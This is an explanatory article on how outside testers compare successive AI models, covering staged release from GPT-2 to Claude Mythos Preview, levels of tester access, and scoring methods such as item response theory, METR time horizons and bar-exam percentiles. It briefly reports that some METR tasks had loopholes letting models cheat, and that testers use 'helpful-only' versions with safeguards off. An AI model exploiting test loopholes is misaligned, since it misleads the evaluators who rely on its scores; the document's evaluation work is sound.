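# Independent testing of successive AI models and the role of staged access

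## Outside testers, model versions and stages of release

Independent testing of successive AI models means that people outside the company that built a model give it the same tasks as earlier models and compare the results. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which most people could not use. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, compared the model with predecessors going back to 2022 and found that it got much further in a simulated attack on a company network.

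The developer, Anthropic, had limited the model to a small group of partners who defend computer systems, according to the security consultancy Airbus Protect (2026). Almost nobody else could repeat the institute's tests. How much such a comparison can show and who can make one are separate questions, but the answer to each affects the other.

### The vocabulary of testing

Most of the models are large language models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training on text. A model version is a model that a developer releases under its own name or number, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. Developers save the model's state from time to time during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. One version name can cover several checkpoints, which may differ in capability. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer checkpoint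 of Mythos Preview under the same name. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's finding that this checkpoint completed a simulated network no model had completed before.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers give to many models. Some benchmarks are lists of questions. Others require the model to do things, such as break into a practice computer, and for these it needs a scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Testers also set a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated attacks, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A score therefore depends on the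 scaffold and the budget as well as the model. Elicitation is the effort testers put into this setup to get a model's best performance.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests and also add filters, known as system-level safeguards, that block some requests or answers. Either safeguard can hide an ability from a tester, since a refusal looks much like a failure in a table of scores. Some testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or ask the developer to turn the filters off.

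### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. As a system becomes more open, outside research becomes easier and misuse becomes harder to control. Developers usually release the most capable models of 2026 in five stages, though they may skip one or stop at any of them.

In the first stage, internal use, only the developer's staff work with the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Outsiders can test it only if the developer lets them inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that developers should do this, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before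 launch. This has begun to change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that studies AI agents, had started to receive access like an employee's. A tester with this kind of access is called an embedded evaluator.

Next the developer gives chosen testers access, typically through an API, a channel by which another program can send the model requests and collect its answers. These testers can run their own tasks on a model the public has not seen. What else they can do depends on the terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the possibilities by depth:

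- With black-box access a tester sends requests and reads answers. The developer may add the model's written reasoning, earlier checkpoints or a helpful-only version.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data.
- White-box access opens the internals fully, so that a tester can inspect and alter the model's internal states while it works.

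Most invited testers get the most limited kind of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch.

In a restricted preview, the developer gives access to partners who want to use the model for their own work. A partner that maintains widely used software might use the model to search its own code for flaws. It will learn a good deal about the model this way, but it will not get a benchmark score to compare with an older model's. Everyone else has to rely on what partners and invited testers publish. For example, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compiled all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities two months after the model was announced.

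Public access through an interface changes outsiders' position the most, because they no longer need permission. Solaiman distinguishes hosted access, where people can do little more than type into a chat window, from API access, where testers can automate thousands of questions and sometimes train the model further. In both cases the developer still runs the model on its own machines, so it can log what users do, limit how fast they send requests, and keep its safeguards on for everyone, including testers.

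Finally, when a model's weights are downloadable, outsiders can run it themselves, examine its internals, retrain it, remove its safeguards, and return years later to exactly the same checkpoint. The largest models need hardware that few academics have, which limits who can do this in practice. Developers also cannot undo the release of weights. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by offering a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

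### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Staged release of language models goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. AI researchers at the time normally published their trained models. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller model and withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It knew some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

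In May 2019 OpenAI published the next larger size of GPT-2 and named its approach "staged release". A third size followed in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, a few outside groups worked with the version that was not yet public. OpenAI listed four partners: Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could detect its output. Each public stage in 2019 released a larger model, whereas the stages of 2026 mostly give more users access to one model. The practice of giving invited partners early access, however, dates from GPT-2.

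The objection that outsiders could not check the results also dates from then. Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that researchers must be able to replicate extraordinary claims. Zhang complained that OpenAI had picked its best samples and had published no comparison with existing open models that would show whether GPT-2 had a better design or was simply larger. This was a little harsh, since OpenAI had published GPT-2's scores beside the previous records on several benchmarks. But Zhang was right that no outsider could rerun those benchmarks on the full model.

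Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, took a middle position on withholding the model. Howard estimated that a competent group could reproduce it for about $100,000, so withholding it would give a couple of months of warning, which Howard thought worthwhile. Withholding it would not stop a foreign power with money to spend on disinformation, but it would keep the model from small organisations, leaving them with fewer defences and less understanding of what it could do. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered Zhang by questioning the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

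Howard's guess about timing was fairly accurate. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at Brown University published their own full-size copy before the official release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe that copy in *OpenGPT-2*. A concern that outlasted the episode was that partners who owe their early access to the developer may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral board choose who gets access.

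### Who the testers are

No such board chooses AI testers in 2026. Safety testing still depends on companies volunteering to work with outsiders, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). There are four main kinds of outside tester, which differ in who pays them and how early they see a model.

Government institutes are publicly funded. AISI is large for the field, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, CAISI (named CAISSI by November 2026), is part of the Commerce Department and has considerably fewer resources. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, by agreement with the companies. They belong to an international network that also includes institutes from Japan, Singapore, Kenya and several other countries. AISI publishes far more about its methods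 and findings than most government testers.

Non-profit evaluators tend to specialise. METR concentrates on whether developers could lose control of AI agents, Apollo Research on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. These organisations were small in January 2026, when METR had between 21 and 50 people and Apollo between 15 and 20. Philanthropy funds much of the field, and AI companies fund some of it. METR is funded by donations, including from AISI, and has taken no money from AI companies, though it accepts large numbers of free tokens from them. These tokens are worth a lot at the budgets agent tests now need, and a developer can stop supplying them, so METR's access is less independent of AI companies than its payroll is.

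Evaluators of this kind get access to unreleased models under confidential contracts, which they negotiate one at a time. At METR, only the researchers on a project know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). Commercial firms have begun to do similar work. Anthropic, for example, has taken on the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator.

Public benchmark trackers, such as Epoch AI, collect scores for many models and publish them side by side. Grants and commissioned work fund much of this. Trackers mostly wait until a model is public and then use it as any customer would, so they need no invitation and can cover nearly every developer. However, their results usually come after release, and they can't test a model during a restricted preview.

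Academics depend on universities and research grants, and they too mostly use public interfaces or downloadable weights. A few get access earlier as partners, as the four institutions did with GPT-2. Academic groups also produce many of the benchmarks that the other testers use.

The developer also shapes what kind of outside help it gets with testing before public release. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations of risky abilities, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on tasks from their field. Only the independent evaluations are likely to produce a score that anyone can compare with an earlier model's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as something its member firms arrange "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to be useful.

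### Why testers compare a model with its predecessors

A model's score is hard to interpret without scores from other versions to compare it with. When OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and it is hard to say whether that is dangerous. But the next size down had scored 6.72, and the size below that 6.07. The final increase in size had evidently added little, and OpenAI wrote that this made it more inclined to release the full model.

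Giving both models the same test also isolates the effect of changing the model. If two results come from different tests, the gap between them may reflect harder tasks, a better scaffold or a bigger token budget. If testers hold all of these fixed and swap only the model, any difference comes from the model and some luck, which repeated runs reduce. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, credits AISI with this advantage in the Mythos case because the institute had run the same cyber tests since 2023, which slightly overstates the continuity. AISI's comparison on easier hacking tasks goes back to a model from November 2022, but its comparison on harder ones starts with models from August 2025, since the institute has had to keep building harder tests as models improved. Like-for-like comparison therefore works only over a limited period, because old models fail everything on a new test and new models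 pass everything on an old one.

Buyers and defenders care more about how a new model differs from the previous one than about its overall capability. A company that already pays for the previous version needs to know what the new one adds. People who protect networks need to know whether a model can now carry out an attack that used to require a skilled human, and AISI followed its Mythos results with advice on security updates, access controls and logging. Comparison with rival models can also cast doubt on a developer's warnings. Epoch AI reports that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

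Safety rules also often depend on whether a model is more capable than the last one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has criteria for "similarly safe" models, so that a small change need not require a full assessment. Charnock and colleagues would base testers' access on the size of the change. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access would suit a significant jump in capability, and white-box access would suit a step-change. Developers' own safety policies also tend to call for a new assessment when a model is clearly more capable than the one before. A finding of little change can therefore save a developer weeks of work before a launch, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer make the comparison.

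## How two versions are placed on one scale

No single test suits models released years apart. The essay *interpreting the metr time horizons post* gives the extreme example of GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which six years later could write a complex program in one go. Testers therefore estimate how hard each question is, then use those estimates to place models given different tests on a common scale.

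### Linking tests through shared questions

Suppose an old model solves half the tasks on an easy test and a new model solves half on a hard one. The scores are equal, but nobody can tell how far apart the models are without knowing how much harder the second test is.

Suppose a third model takes both tests and solves 75% of the easy one and 25% of the hard one. Its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 3 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 3 on the hard test, a ninefold difference. If the tasks within each test are about equally hard, the new model should have nine times the old model's odds on any given task. We can therefore estimate, without running the new model on the easy test, that it would probably solve about 90% of the tasks.

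The link can be a model that took both tests or a set of questions that appears in both. Without either, a tester could add the same number to all the abilities and difficulties for one test, and the results would fit just as well. A faulty link also distorts the comparison. If the third model had seen the easy test's answers in training, its 75% would be too high, which would make the hard test look harder than it is and overstate the new model's ability.

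Item response theory, a method from educational testing, places many models on one scale by estimating their ability and the difficulty of thousands of questions together. CAISI (2026) used it to fill a gap in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been scored on only some of a set of 285 hacking challenges. CAISI estimated the model's ability from its answers to those challenges and the difficulty of the rest from other models' answers, then inferred a score of 32% for the full set.

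### CAISI's one-parameter formula

CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory:

p = σ(θ − δ)

The formula p = σ(θ − δ) gives the probability p that a given AI model solves a given task, where θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives p/(1 − p) = e^(θ − δ), so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every task. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because it describes each task by a single number, its difficulty.

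CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. The table behind the May 2026 ratings covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so a benchmark with hundreds of tasks could not outweigh one with thirty simply by having more tasks. It also controlled token budgets and scaffolds.

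The raw values of θ are small and awkward to read, so CAISI converts them to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. One unit of θ equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 points, and a 200-point difference roughly triples the odds. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the difference between two ratings from the same fit can be converted into odds.

In the May table, GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260 ± 28 and Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 ± 27, where the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The 261-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 4.5 times those of Opus 4.6 (10^(261/400) ≈ 4.5). If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 4.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve the task about 82% of the time (4.5/5.5). Combining the two intervals gives a factor between 3.6 and 5.6, so the 82% could be as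 low as 78% or as high as 85%.

The same 261 points make less difference on tasks that are very easy or very hard for Opus. GPT-5.5's success rate is about 33% on a task Opus solves 10% of the time, and about 98% on a task Opus solves 90% of the time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI faces a messier problem, since it draws on dozens of benchmarks and most models have taken only a minority of them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index treats each whole benchmark as if it were one question:

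score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a model can go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything with a modest improvement in capability. Epoch fits all three sets of numbers together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks.

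Many different sets of numbers fit the scores equally well. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two appear in its table without margins of error. Lewis points out in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis* (2026), a critique of all these scales, that an earlier choice of units had put GPT-5 at 2.7.

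Scores for three successive versions of Claude Opus show how small a difference the index can detect. Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 (90% interval 148.0 to 152.7), Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6), and Opus 4.7 scores 155.9 (154.1 to 157.7). The gain from 4.5 to 4.6 is fairly well supported, but the 0.9-point gain from 4.6 to 4.7 is about half the margin of error on either score and might not be real.

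Because slopes differ between benchmarks, a one-point difference on Epoch's index doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds of success. A five-point difference changes the odds much more on a steep benchmark than on a shallow one. Epoch accepts this so that it can use nearly any benchmark.

### Time horizons

METR takes the difficulty of a task from people instead of from other models' results. As it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The average is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person. METR then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

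p = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, α is the slope of the curve for this AI model, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If α were 1 (with natural logarithms), the odds of success would be h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon would then solve a one-hour task 67% of the time, a half-hour task 80% of the time and a four-hour task 33% of the time. Its 80% horizon would be half an hour.

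A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, although people often take it to mean that the model works by itself for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average, and results vary a good deal between tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved roughly a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

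The horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and revised 53 because some had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When METR measured some old models again, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The ratio between their horizons rose from about 16 to about 59, although neither model had changed.

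METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise. All the new estimates lie roughly within the old margins of error, which were wide. Evaluators should therefore compare two versions only on the same suite, but this isn't always possible. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, in part because some of the others were no longer available.

Using a different set of tasks can change the estimated time horizon even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to another benchmark and gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.6 to 24.1 hours. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from about two to eight hours, so the two intervals don't overlap.

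The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the margins on each horizon by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend across models hardly changed, because an error that makes every task look too short lowers every model's horizon by a similar proportion. For the same reason, the ratio between two versions' horizons is more reliable than either horizon alone.

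### Sampling error and ceilings

A test is a sample of the questions a tester might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, includes results for two Anthropic models, the restricted Mythos Preview and the public Opus 4.8. CAISI tested both with their system-level safeguards turned off. The ± figures below are standard errors, which are about half as wide as the 95% intervals in the May ratings. The last column gives the gap between the two models, with its standard error, calculated from CAISI's figures.

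| Test | What the model must do | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 95.0 ± 3.5 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | −0.7 ± 3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 2.0 ± 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 2.5 ± 2.1 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a tool in another programming language | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 19.4 ± 4.7 |
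| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 17.2 ± 4.1 |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on a browser component | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 19.1 ± 1.6 |

For a test of n separate questions, the standard error of a score p is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 92.9% has a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be luck. On GPQA Diamond the gap is less than one standard error, so the test doesn't distinguish the two models. CAISI would need roughly 1,500 questions for a two-point gap to exceed that threshold of twice its standard error.

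On ExploitBench the gap is 19 points, about twelve times its standard error. That multiple is probably a little too high. The test covers only 41 security flaws, all in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and an error of 1.1 points seems too small to account for the luck of which flaws were chosen. But even if the true error were four times larger, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

The table also shows a ceiling effect, because Mythos Preview has little room to do better where Opus 4.8 scores around 90% or more. If Mythos Preview had 2.6 times Opus's odds of success on every task, roughly the ratio on PortBench, the GPQA Diamond score would rise from 91% to only about 96%. Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions that make 100% impossible to reach. The GPQA result is therefore compatible with either no improvement or a considerable one.

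The mathematics tests were even less able to separate the models, because all five models in the July assessment scored at least 95% on all three tests. CAISI found that leaving out a particular prompt lowered these scores by 5–10%, which is more than the difference between the best and worst models. GPT-5.5 scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on one of the tests. The zero error is an artefact of the formula, which uses p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of problems solved, and so gives zero whenever p is 1. The test has 30 problems, and a model that could solve 95% of all such problems would still get a random 30 all correct about one time in five.

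Time horizons also have a ceiling. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its January suite, which had few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. METR published its next results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These were based on much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

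### Comparing answers question by question

The gaps in the table are calculated as if the two models' results were unrelated, although both models answered the same questions. Much of the luck in a score comes from which questions the test happens to include, and unusually hard ones lower both models' scores. A tester who has the individual answers can remove this shared luck by looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the rest have no bearing on which model is better.

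On GPQA Diamond, the two scores correspond to 184 and 180 correct answers out of 198. If the models disagreed on 24 questions and Mythos Preview was right on 14 of them, the difference could easily be chance. If they disagreed on only four and Mythos Preview was right every time, the evidence would be stronger but still weak, since four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. Even pairing the results question by question therefore can't reliably separate the models on so short a test. On a test of 1,000 questions, the same two-point gap might consist of 25 questions that only the newer model got right and 5 that only the older one did. The paired gap would then be 3.7 standard errors, against 1.6 if the tester had compared only the totals.

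METR moved to new testing software in January. The model o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) under the old software and 78 minutes (interval 39 to 150) under the new one. These intervals overlap too much to show a difference, but when METR compared o3's scores task by task, it found that the model had done significantly better under the old software, as had GPT-4o. This was one model under two setups, but the arithmetic is the same for two versions under one setup.

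Outsiders can do this only if the tester publishes individual results. METR makes its raw data public, whereas CAISI's July report gives only totals.

### Whether ability is one number

CAISI's formula gives each model one ability score for all kinds of task. This simplification has some support, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do across different mental tests. CAISI chose the formula partly because it predicted results well. Even Lewis, who doubts the scale marked along this single axis, accepts that one axis summarises benchmark results fairly well.

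CAISI's July results don't fit the formula exactly. The formula gives each model a single ability, so the more able of two models should have the better chance on every task. But Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified (87.1 ± 1.5 to 81.0 ± 1.8) and lower on PortBench (60.7 ± 4.0 to 78.0 ± 2.6). Both benchmarks test software engineering, and both gaps are more than twice their standard error. Contamination may explain some of this, because SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench is not.

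An overall rating therefore depends on which benchmarks it includes and how they are weighted. CAISI reasonably weights five domains equally, but a company that wants a programming assistant has no reason to care as much about competition mathematics as about code. Lewis points out that adding several difficult coding benchmarks to Epoch's index would make it favour models that are good at code, even if they had not improved in any other way. CAISI partly avoids this problem by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks.

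Time horizons are also uneven. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its suite consists mostly of software tasks that can be scored automatically. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A single number is enough to tell that GPT-5.5 is generally stronger than Opus 4.6, but it is a poor guide to how much better GPT-5.5 will be at a particular job. In CAISI's May table, its lead was 25 percentage points on hacking challenges and 2 on SWE-Bench Verified.

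### Whether equal steps are equal gains

When a scale has evenly spaced marks, people tend to compare distances on it, for instance by asking whether the latest version improved more than the one before it. This works only if equal steps represent equal improvement everywhere on the scale, and there is direct evidence that on the time-horizon scale they do not. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

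CAISI's and Epoch's scales also space the models differently. Both rank GPT-5.4 mini lowest, then Opus 4.6, then GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale the two gaps are nearly equal, at 250 and 261 points. On Epoch's they are 5.7 and 3.7 points, so the upper gap is about a third smaller. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be noise, but the organisations also used different tests and formulas, so the spacing need not match even with perfect data.

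Lewis concludes that such scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4. Item response theory has a similar problem, because the spacing between scores comes largely from the choice of the logistic curve, and other curves would do. Lewis notes that the paper behind Epoch's index also reports results for a straight line that levels off at the top and bottom. It fitted the data about equally well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). Changing the curve mostly preserves the order of the models but changes the distances between them.

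Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis thinks this makes the problem worse. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If ability were proportional to hours, this update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is a little more than one doubling. On Epoch's index, it is 5 points, a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

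The best reply is that differences on CAISI's scale do have a meaning, because they describe the odds of solving tasks like those in the test. The prediction that GPT-5.5 will solve 82% of the tasks that Opus 4.6 solves half the time goes beyond rank, and a tester could run those tasks and find it wrong. Lewis largely grants this, but answers that being better at answering mathematics questions is not the same as being better at mathematics. That seems right, but it is an objection more to what the tests cover than to the scale. People can also compare large gaps without an exact unit. In Lewis's own example, democracy, almost everyone would agree that the gap between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States.

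The objection invalidates claims such as "twice as capable" and weakens any argument that one update was slightly bigger than the last. It has little effect on the statement that Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 earned 38%, because that comparison doesn't require a common scale.

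## Exams written for people

CAISI's and Epoch AI's scales mostly compare models with one another, while professional exams, such as those that license American lawyers and doctors, also let testers compare models with people. An exam board has already written the questions, set a pass mark and recorded how thousands of people scored. The format tends to stay the same for years, so testers can give successive models the same exam.

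The best-known example is the Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use to license lawyers. It takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo about a case. Each state sets its own pass mark. New York and Illinois required 266 points when GPT-4 took the exam, and 270 was enough in nearly every state that used it.

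### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the bar exam

In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave the exam's multiple-choice questions to seven OpenAI models. Guessing would earn 25%, and the average student scored about 68%. A version of GPT-3, which OpenAI first released in 2020, scored 34.2%, GPT-3.5 scored 45.1%, an early ChatGPT 49.2% and GPT-4 75.7%. Some of the same researchers had reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) that GPT-3.5 scored 50.3% with its best prompt. They had predicted that a model might pass this part of the exam within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so in about three.

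OpenAI published the result for the full exam in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 scored 298, which OpenAI put at around the 90th percentile of test-takers, and GPT-3.5 scored 213, at around the 10th. Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure. The jump of 80 percentile points was oddly large compared with GPT-4's gains of 40 on the law school admission test and zero on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants.

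Katz and colleagues had worked with an early version of GPT-4, so this was also invited testing. They could not search the training data for the exam questions, so they relied on OpenAI, which searched and found none.

### How the comparison group changes the percentile

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted GPT-4's score of 298 for the sake of argument and compared it with the performance of four groups of people. The table shows the results.

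| Comparison group | GPT-4 (298 points) | GPT-3.5 (213 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat in February | about 90th percentile | 2nd |
| Everyone who sat in July | 68th | 1st |
| People sitting for the first time | 62nd | 2nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 0 |

The body that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not say where it got its percentile for GPT-4. The likely source is a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But many people who fail in July retake the exam in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score was about 264 in February 2019 and 282 in July 2018, so the February chart compares GPT-4 with a much weaker group. On the July 2018 chart, the latest for a July exam, GPT-4's score of 298 is only at the 68th percentile.

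About 23% of July candidates are repeaters too. Nobody publishes the distribution of first-timers' scores, so Martínez estimated it. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, so the mean for the whole exam is 287.6. Martínez assumed a normal distribution and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score was 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

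For a comparison with qualified lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, about 31% of first-timers. GPT-4 had beaten 62% of first-timers, but half of those had failed. It therefore beat 31 of the remaining 69 in every hundred, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which its tables assign to a score of 300.)

The right comparison group depends on the question. First-timers are a sensible choice for judging GPT-4 as an exam candidate, and people who passed are a better one for judging it against lawyers. It is hard to think of a question that February's candidates would suit best. To compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, however, the exam scores are enough. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher regardless of the group, whereas its gain in percentile points ranges from 45 among people who passed to 88 among February's candidates. Martínez still considers the improvement impressive.

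Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost exactly the same result, 75.6%, but the essay scores make the 298 less certain than it looks. Katz and colleagues graded the essays themselves, without the official marking guide or an examiner's training, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers who marked blinded samples gave the same scores or higher ones, which is some reassurance. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-timers on the written half but would still pass the exam easily.

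The same model's score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when Martínez simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when the prompt explained the task and included worked examples. Among first-time test takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

### Finance exams

Investment professionals take three levels of exam to become a Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA). Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, collected 980 questions from mock exams and gave them to nine models, including four generations from OpenAI and two from Google. Level I had 540 multiple-choice questions and Level II had 176, based on short case studies. Level III had 264, half of which required a written answer. One prompt asked for the answer alone, and another told the model to think step by step. These are the percentage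 scores with the step-by-step prompt:

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.4 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 |

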